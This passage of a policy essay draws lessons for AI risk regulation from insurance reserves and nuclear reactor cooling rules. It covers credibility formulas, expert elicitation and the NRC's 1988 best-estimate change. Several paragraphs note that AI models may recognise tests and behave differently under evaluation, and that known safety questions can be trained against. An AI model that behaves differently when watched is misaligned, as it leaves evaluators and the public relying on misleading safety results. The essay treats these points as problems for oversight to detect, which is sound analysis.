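In the second row, the fair premium falls from $500 million to $250 million once the developer adopts the measure. In the third row, insurance removes even the weak incentive the developer had before. The result depends on whether the insurer can tell a real safety measure from a cosmetic one and charges accordingly.

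Trout finds that insurance is most useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers can leave a company that might hurt them, which already puts some pressure on it, but people outside the company don't have that option. Frontier AI has several of the problems that insurance might correct, including a race for market share and founders prone to overconfidence. One developer's accident would also hurt the reputation of the others, so each has too little reason to prevent its own.

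Whether insurers correct these problems depends on the type of risk, the policyholders, the insurers themselves and the structure of the market. Some insurers have charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout proposes a narrow legal mandate that leads to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. The insurer would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and without competitors it would have no need to underprice to win business. The mandate would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, known as pure captives. Life insurers used captives to escape their formula reserves. Trout also finds that insurance works best where the law makes one party liable without proof of fault, and doesn't expect any of this to happen without government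 action.

An insurer's financial interest in preventing an accident stops at the policy limit. If the accident in the example could do $1 trillion of damage and the policy paid $50 billion, halving the chance of it would be worth $250 million to the insurer but $5 billion to society. A mutual would have a further conflict, since the developers whose margins it judged would own it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. The paper does not compare insurance in detail with licensing or direct supervision, and its argument is stronger for adding insurance to public review than for replacing public review with it. An insurer would also have to compete with the AI Office, AISI and the developers for the same scarce specialists.

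### Does a formula need fewer people?

As supporters of formulas argue, an official can check compliance by simple subtraction, but someone still has to set the number, keep it up to date and make sure that the score is right.

Insurance regulators put a lot of work into the prescribed parts of their rules. The American Academy of Actuaries' webinar described recent updates to their standard assumptions for variable annuities about death rates, expenses and how often customers leave. One update accidentally turned a table that had been a ceiling into a floor, and the regulators had to correct it with another amendment. In 2025 they approved no new mortality tables for customers outside the United States, partly for lack of time, so insurers had to keep using American tables, raised where necessary. Good tables also need data, so from 2027 the NAIC will collect death records for group annuities,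 aiming to cover about 90 percent of the industry's experience of group pensions.

AI regulators have far fewer staff. The Code's chairs warned that the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations could capture hundreds of AI models within a few years. They suggested raising it, adding capability tests, or giving developers a quick way to argue that a model above it shouldn't be covered. Each of these options needs staff, and so does leaving the threshold unchanged. If it captured 200 AI models, a safety unit of 40 people would have five models per person, most of them unremarkable.

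Checking the inputs takes the most skill. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, criticised the Act for basing its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as computation and test results. A prescribed margin would not reduce that need, because the regulator would still be adding the margin to a score the developer produced.

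Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 developers each release two major AI models a year and each model needs tests for four dangers, making 120 tests a year. Repeating a test properly takes four person-weeks, and reviewing the developer's argument for its margin takes three. If a formula made those reviews unnecessary, it would save 360 person-weeks a year, or the work of eight staff at 45 weeks each.

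| | Regulator repeats every test | Regulator repeats one test in four |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed margin | 480 person-weeks, about 11 staff | 120 person-weeks, about 3 staff |
| Developer's own margin, with full review | 840 person-weeks, about 19 staff | 480 person-weeks, about 11 staff |

The formula saves eight people in either case. That is a fifth of the EU's safety unit, though the people needed to set and revise the margin would reduce the saving. A regulator that used a formula and repeated every test would need as many people as one that reviewed every margin and repeated a quarter of the tests. So the formula keeps staffing low only if the regulator trusts most of the scores without repeating the tests.

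A prescribed margin also requires less work from specialists. Once a regulator has reliable scores, a generalist can apply the margin, much as state financial analysts handle much of an insurer's filing, and the specialists can spend their time on testing. Under a principles-based requirement, the same specialists would also have to argue with developers about every allowance. The NAIC's arrangement suggests a way to share that work, since a small regulator doesn't need a full team if it can borrow one. AI regulators could likewise pool their testers and have one body repeat tests for all of them, although each would first need the legal right to share what developers had told it.

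## Can outsiders check the estimate?

Even if regulators pool their testers, most of the evidence stays among officials. Researchers, journalists and rival firms might catch errors that officials miss, but the developer's report may be secret, the risk model in it may be too complex to follow, and the AI model itself may behave in ways that even its makers can't explain. Publishing the report solves only the first problem. An independent calculation can test a risk model that outsiders can't follow, and experiments can show how a poorly understood AI model behaves.

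### Reports that only regulators see

US life insurers publish the size of their reserves but not the reasoning behind them. The Standard Valuation Law makes each insurer's yearly report on its risk model confidential, and the NAIC publishes only general findings that don't identify companies. Customers can learn that reviewers found parts of many reports unclear, but not whether their own insurer's report was one of them.

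Vermont Statutes Online's *Confidentiality*, one state's version of the law, keeps secret the report, the actuary's supporting memorandum, claims data that could identify a company or a person, and the related working papers. Nobody can obtain these through a public-records request or use them in a private lawsuit against the insurer, and officials may not testify about them in such a lawsuit. The insurance commissioner may use them to take action against the company, and may share the reports with other regulators, the police and the actuaries' disciplinary board if the recipients agree to keep them secret.

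There are good reasons for the secrecy. An insurer's forecast of which customers will leave is valuable to its competitors, and a company that feared lawsuits would write a more guarded report. But it also shuts out competitors' actuaries, who could probably spot an optimistic assumption faster than anyone else.

If an insurer cites any part of the report in its marketing or releases part of it to the news media, the whole report stops being confidential, so the insurer can't publicize only the favorable parts. AI developers face no such rule. When Anthropic reported that it was below its threshold of 2 for faster AI research, only readers of the private version could work out that the figure was 1.97.

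Vermont's rule would be too broad for AI, because a full safety report may describe weaknesses that would help an attacker. A narrower version could require a developer that publicises a safety result to publish the numbers behind it, from the test score to each allowance in the margin. Outsiders could then redo the arithmetic without learning how to misuse the AI model.

| | What the regulator receives | What the public can read |
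|---|---|---|
| US life insurers | The full report on the risk model and supporting data | The size of the reserves, and findings that name no company |
| Developers under the EU Code | The justification of the margin, the elicitation method and sample test outputs | Summaries, where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk |
| Large developers in California | Reports of critical safety incidents | The safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

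The EU's arrangement is similar to the insurance one, but secrecy matters more under the Code. An insurer's customers can rely on the minimum set by formula even if they never see the risk model. The Code sets no number that limits the developer's judgment, so the public has to trust a justification that it mostly can't read.

### How insurers earn the right to use their own data

Even outsiders who could read every report would need data to compare the estimates with. Life insurers have records of deaths, and actuaries have a way to decide how much weight, which they call credibility, to give those records.

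One standard method starts from chance variation. If an insurer expects $n$ deaths, the actual number will typically differ from that by about the square root of $n$. With 1,537 deaths, the typical difference is about 39, or 2.6 percent, and the count will be within 5 percent of its expected value about 95 percent of the time. An actuary who accepts that precision gives full weight to a record of 1,537 deaths and partial weight to a smaller one:

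$$Z = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{1537}}\right)$$

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own experience} + (1 - Z) \times \text{industry table}$$

Suppose that several insurers of different sizes all record 80 percent of the deaths that the industry table predicts.

| Deaths recorded | Weight on the insurer's own data | Estimate, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 98% |
| 154 | 32% | 94% |
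| 553 | 60% | 88% |
| 1,537 or more | 100% | 80% |

The smallest insurer has to rely almost entirely on the table rate, because a count of 15 deaths could easily be low by luck. Real calculations also allow for the size of each policy, since one large claim can outweigh many small ones. But anyone who knows the number of deaths and the formula can check the weight, and no insurer can claim more credit because its actuaries feel confident.

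The same method gives an AI developer's own record almost no weight, because severe harms are too rare to estimate a rate from, and AI has no industry table to supply the rest of the estimate. A record without catastrophes doesn't help much either. Suppose 100 AI models were each in use for a year without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 3 percent per model per year, that record would still occur about one time in 20, so it is weak evidence against any risk below 3 percent. Confirming the target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one in ten million a year, with the same confidence would take about 30 million model-years without a catastrophe.

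### Tests and experts in place of claims

Touzet and colleagues attribute the uncertainty partly to this lack of history and partly to outsiders' lack of access to developers' AI models. Estimates of AI risk therefore start with capability tests, and someone has to judge what a score implies about harm.

Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to risk. A benchmark usually measures several abilities at once, and a high score on general reasoning does not necessarily mean high risk. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) adds that an AI model with unremarkable general scores may still help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and recommends adding tests that measure harmful behaviour directly. Such tests are still immature. The study cites a survey of 144 of them, many of which are very narrow or use AI-written questions, which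 can be unreliable.

Publishing the tests would not let outsiders check the estimate reliably, because a developer that knows the questions can train an AI model to answer them safely. For this reason, MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps some of the prompts in its safety benchmark private. Outsiders can then trust the score more but can't inspect everything behind it. A regulator could hold the private questions itself and let independent experts review them under a confidentiality agreement.

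Some AI models also show signs of recognising tests, which weakens test results as evidence. Developers such as OpenAI report these signs in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. If a model behaves differently in a test than in normal use, an outsider who repeats the test will get the same misleading result.

Where tests can't answer a question, developers and researchers ask experts for probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which organisers check how well each expert judges uncertainty. They might first ask 20 questions with known answers and have the expert give, for each, a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. About 18 of the ranges should contain it. An expert who manages only 10 is overconfident, so the organisers can give that expert's later answers less weight. But experts can be well calibrated on these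 questions and still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

How the organisers combine the answers can matter more than the answers themselves. In an invented example, five experts estimate the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, the ordinary average is 2.2 percent, and the geometric mean, another common method, is 0.25 percent. A regulator with a limit of 1 percent would approve the AI model based on the median but stop it based on the average. Unless the developer publishes the individual answers, an outsider who sees "0.1 percent, based on expert judgment" can't know that one of the five experts put the chance at 10 percent.

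Published estimates of AI risk seldom give an amount of harm with a range. Such a range would be wide. Anterola and colleagues, for example, start from a cybercrime total of between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. If experts judged that a new AI model would add between 2 and 10 percent to that total, to use invented percentages, the added harm would range from $2 billion a year (combining the two low figures) to $100 billion a year (combining the two high ones).

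The two extremes are unlikely to occur together, so a Monte Carlo simulation would typically give a narrower range, roughly $3 billion to $60 billion. If the regulator's limit were $20 billion, this range would support either decision. The developer could report a central figure just below the limit, and no outsider could prove it wrong. Requiring the developer to report the top of the range would at least show readers what they were accepting.

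### Prescribed pessimism in reactor cooling

In the 1970s, nuclear regulators also had to set a margin for an accident with no record of claims to learn from. If a large pipe in a reactor breaks, the cooling water rushes out as steam. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep releasing heat, so emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the metal cladding around the fuel gets too hot. The legal limit is 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

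In January 1974 the United States adopted rules that prescribed how to calculate the peak temperature. The rules allowed only one method, with about 40 required or acceptable features, according to a paper on decay heat from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over nuclear safety in 1975.

The method is still in force as *Appendix K to Part 50* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A plant owner must assume that the products of the chain reaction give off 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 standard predicted. The owner must normally also assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument errors. Together these assumptions raise that source of heat by about 22 percent. The calculation must also assume the most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment and the most severe of a range of possible breaks.

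Other rules restrict what the owner may count as cooling. Once steam insulates a section of fuel, the owner must assume that water cannot cool it efficiently again while the coolant is still escaping, even if the calculated conditions would seem to allow it. In one common type of reactor, the owner must also treat all the emergency water injected during part of that phase as lost.

Officials could check that a company had followed these rules. But nobody could tell from the result how much margin the assumptions added, because nobody had a realistic calculation to compare it with. A plant with a calculated temperature of 2,150°F might be close to danger or very far from it.

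### The experiments behind the 1988 change

Researchers checked the estimate by causing the accident on purpose. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes a 50-megawatt test reactor in Idaho that engineers built to behave like a full-size plant. Researchers ran 44 experiments there over nine years, including several with large pipe breaks in which nuclear fuel supplied the heat. They gradually made the breaks more severe, bringing conditions closer to the licensing limits, and sometimes deliberately weakened the emergency cooling.

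The fuel stayed well below the temperature limit under the conditions tested, and little of the emergency water escaped. The fuel often cooled sharply while the coolant was still rushing out, which the computer programs of the time could not calculate accurately. The prescribed assumptions about lost water and cooling had both been pessimistic.

The team then checked whether the early cooling was real, because thermometers attached to the outside of the fuel rods added surface area that might have helped cool them. Experiments elsewhere and further analysis of the Idaho data showed that the cooling was real, but that the thermometers had slightly changed the accident and lowered the first temperature peak. AI evaluators have a similar problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but they have no separate test rig that can isolate the effect as well.

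The experiments also showed an error in the other direction. The Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, an equation on the list of acceptable methods, overestimated how fast heat left the fuel under certain conditions, so it could make a plant look safer than it was. The NRC took it off the list but let companies keep it in already-approved risk models because those models were still very cautious overall. If a later change to such a model lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more, the company could no longer use the equation where it gave unsafe results. A formula can therefore be cautious overall and still contain an unsafe part, which may matter once someone removes the caution elsewhere.

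The NRC changed the rule in September 1988. The Federal Register (1988), the government's journal of new regulations, sets out its reasons. A plant owner may now use a best-estimate calculation, which tries to describe what would really happen, as long as the owner also states how uncertain the result is. The NRC accepted a test at the 95th percentile:

$$T_{95} < 2200\,^{\circ}\text{F}$$

Here $T_{95}$ is the temperature that the plant has a 95 percent chance of staying below, according to the calculation and after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose the prescribed method gives 2,150°F for a plant. A realistic calculation gives 1,450°F, and the allowance for uncertainty adds 350°F, so $T_{95}$ is 1,800°F. The plant has not changed, but its calculated margin has grown from 50°F to 400°F, and its owner can ask for permission to use some of that margin to run at higher power.

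One critic told the NRC that the change was illegal because it rested only on saving money, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that the conservatisms had "served the public well in 1974", when uncertainty was great, but that keeping an unnecessary margin diverted money from other safety work. It also judged that a 5 percent increase in power would add negligible risk. An anonymous objector from inside the industry said that experts there would be afraid to comment. The NRC dismissed this for lack of evidence, but such evidence is hard to get from people who are afraid to speak. Employees of AI developers might have similar fears about contradicting an estimate in public.

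The critics' worry about cost savings had some basis, since relief from operating limits was one of the NRC's stated aims. But the evidence for the change was strong. The research took more than a decade, and the NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* summarises it and lists 736 references that outsiders could look up.

The 95 percent standard also depends on the accident being rare. The NRC judged a large pipe break so improbable that the choice between the two methods had little effect on public risk. The 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit matters only if such a break occurs. Someone will almost certainly try to misuse an AI model with millions of users, so a margin with a 5 percent chance of being too small would protect the public much less than it does in a reactor.

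The prescribed method remained an option. Seventeen of the 21 commenters who addressed the question wanted to keep it indefinitely, some because switching would burden owners who had nothing to gain from a realistic analysis. According to an NRC paper from about 2000, most cooling evaluations still used it. By then owners were planning to install more accurate instruments so they could justify assuming less than 1.02 times the licensed power. In 1999 the NRC allowed a 1 percent power increase on these grounds.

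### Checking a risk model that nobody can read through

A best-estimate program divides a reactor into many small volumes and solves equations for mass, energy and momentum across them. Most reviewers would learn very little from reading the code. The NRC instead wrote its own programs and developed its own way of measuring their uncertainty, partly to audit companies' submissions. It had concluded from 20 years of experience that independent analysis with independent methods was the most effective way to review a new method.

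An AI regulator could do the same by building its own estimate of how much a cyberattack model would add to criminal losses, then comparing the result with the developer's. A large difference would show which assumptions to ask about. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because two teams can overlook the same thing. Outside reviewers of the NRC's own method were generally favourable, but some questioned whether anyone could demonstrate it for every phase of an accident.

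NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) adds requirements that make such comparisons easier. A realistic risk model should predict the average of the experimental data instead of a cautious limit, and the allowance for error should appear separately so that reviewers can see both the estimate and the margin. Owners may also leave out pessimistic combinations of conditions that could never occur together, such as those from the start and end of the fuel's life. An AI developer that adds all its allowances at full size would need a similar argument before leaving any out.

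The 1988 rule also prevents companies from leaving out errors because they offset each other. A company must tell the NRC within 30 days if corrections to its risk model change the calculated temperature by more than 50°F, and the NRC adds up the sizes of the changes, whether they raise or lower the temperature. If one correction raises the temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 35°F, the net change is only 5°F, but the total is 75°F and the company must report it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that raised its allowance for weak elicitation by 4 points and cut its allowance for later gains by 4 would have to report 8 points of changes, even though its margin stayed the same.

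The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal from July 2026, would let plant owners with an approved programme for testing their methods and measuring uncertainty change some calculation methods without asking the agency first. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). An executive order required the overhaul, whereas the 1988 change followed a long series of experiments on one type of accident. If the NRC adopts the proposal, outsiders will have to rely more on each company's own checks.

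### What the equivalent experiments would be for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has far more uses and develops faster and less predictably. Hatz argues that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still be instructive. The Idaho experiments are a useful case because only some of their features would carry over to AI.

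Cyberattacks are the most promising area for checking estimates. Researchers could build a copy of a company's network and let an AI model attack it without harming anyone. The NRC's guide distinguishes between tests of a single effect and simulations of a whole accident, and AI needs both. An earlier invented example multiplied an 80 percent chance of success at each of five stages to get a 33 percent chance for the whole attack, which assumes that the stages are independent. But an attack that gets through one stage may have found a weakness that makes the next one easier. If 60 of 100 complete attacks succeeded, the multiplication would have understated the risk by almost half, and no further testing of single stages would have revealed the error. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to ignore such links between stages.

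The experiments should also grow more severe. In the last of the Idaho experiments, in July 1985, researchers deliberately caused severe fuel damage. Evaluators could begin with an ordinary user and a small token budget, then add better tools, skilled helpers and more computation, and finally remove the safeguards. This would show how quickly the danger rises with an attacker's resources, which a single pass-or-fail score can't.

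To estimate how much an AI model could help people make biological weapons, researchers can compare how well groups with and without the model do harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. They can't test the remaining steps to an actual outbreak. The NRC's guide says engineers who apply an equation beyond the range of its data must judge the effect of doing so and include that in the uncertainty. By that standard, the margin for biological weapons should stay wide however good the laboratory results are, because the final steps are always outside the data.

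The risk of losing human control is even harder to check. A simulated workplace can show how an AI model acts when it has a chance to disobey, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Evaluators could compare its conduct in tests with a sample of ordinary use, much as the reactor team compared fuel rods with and without thermometers. If the two matched, that would give some reassurance about everyday behaviour, but little about situations that seldom arise in ordinary use.

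Reactor experiments stay useful because water boils the same way in every plant. A developer may replace its AI model within months, so a detailed study of one model would soon describe a model few people use. Experiments would be more useful if they looked for relationships that hold across models, such as how much scores rise with the token budget, or how often success on a test predicts success in a complete attack. If a relationship held over several generations, a developer could use it to justify a smaller allowance for the next model, and outsiders could check the calculation from published results.

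Such a programme would also need an owner other than the developers. The NRC paid for the first Idaho experiments and a consortium of ten countries paid for the later ones, so the results did not belong to any company that needed a licence. The rule changed 14 years after the original formula was adopted. AI regulators could not wait that long, but they could set pessimistic allowances at the start and relax each one separately when experiments support it. If the relationships measured in the experiments changed with every new generation of AI models, the results would give no reason to relax the allowances.
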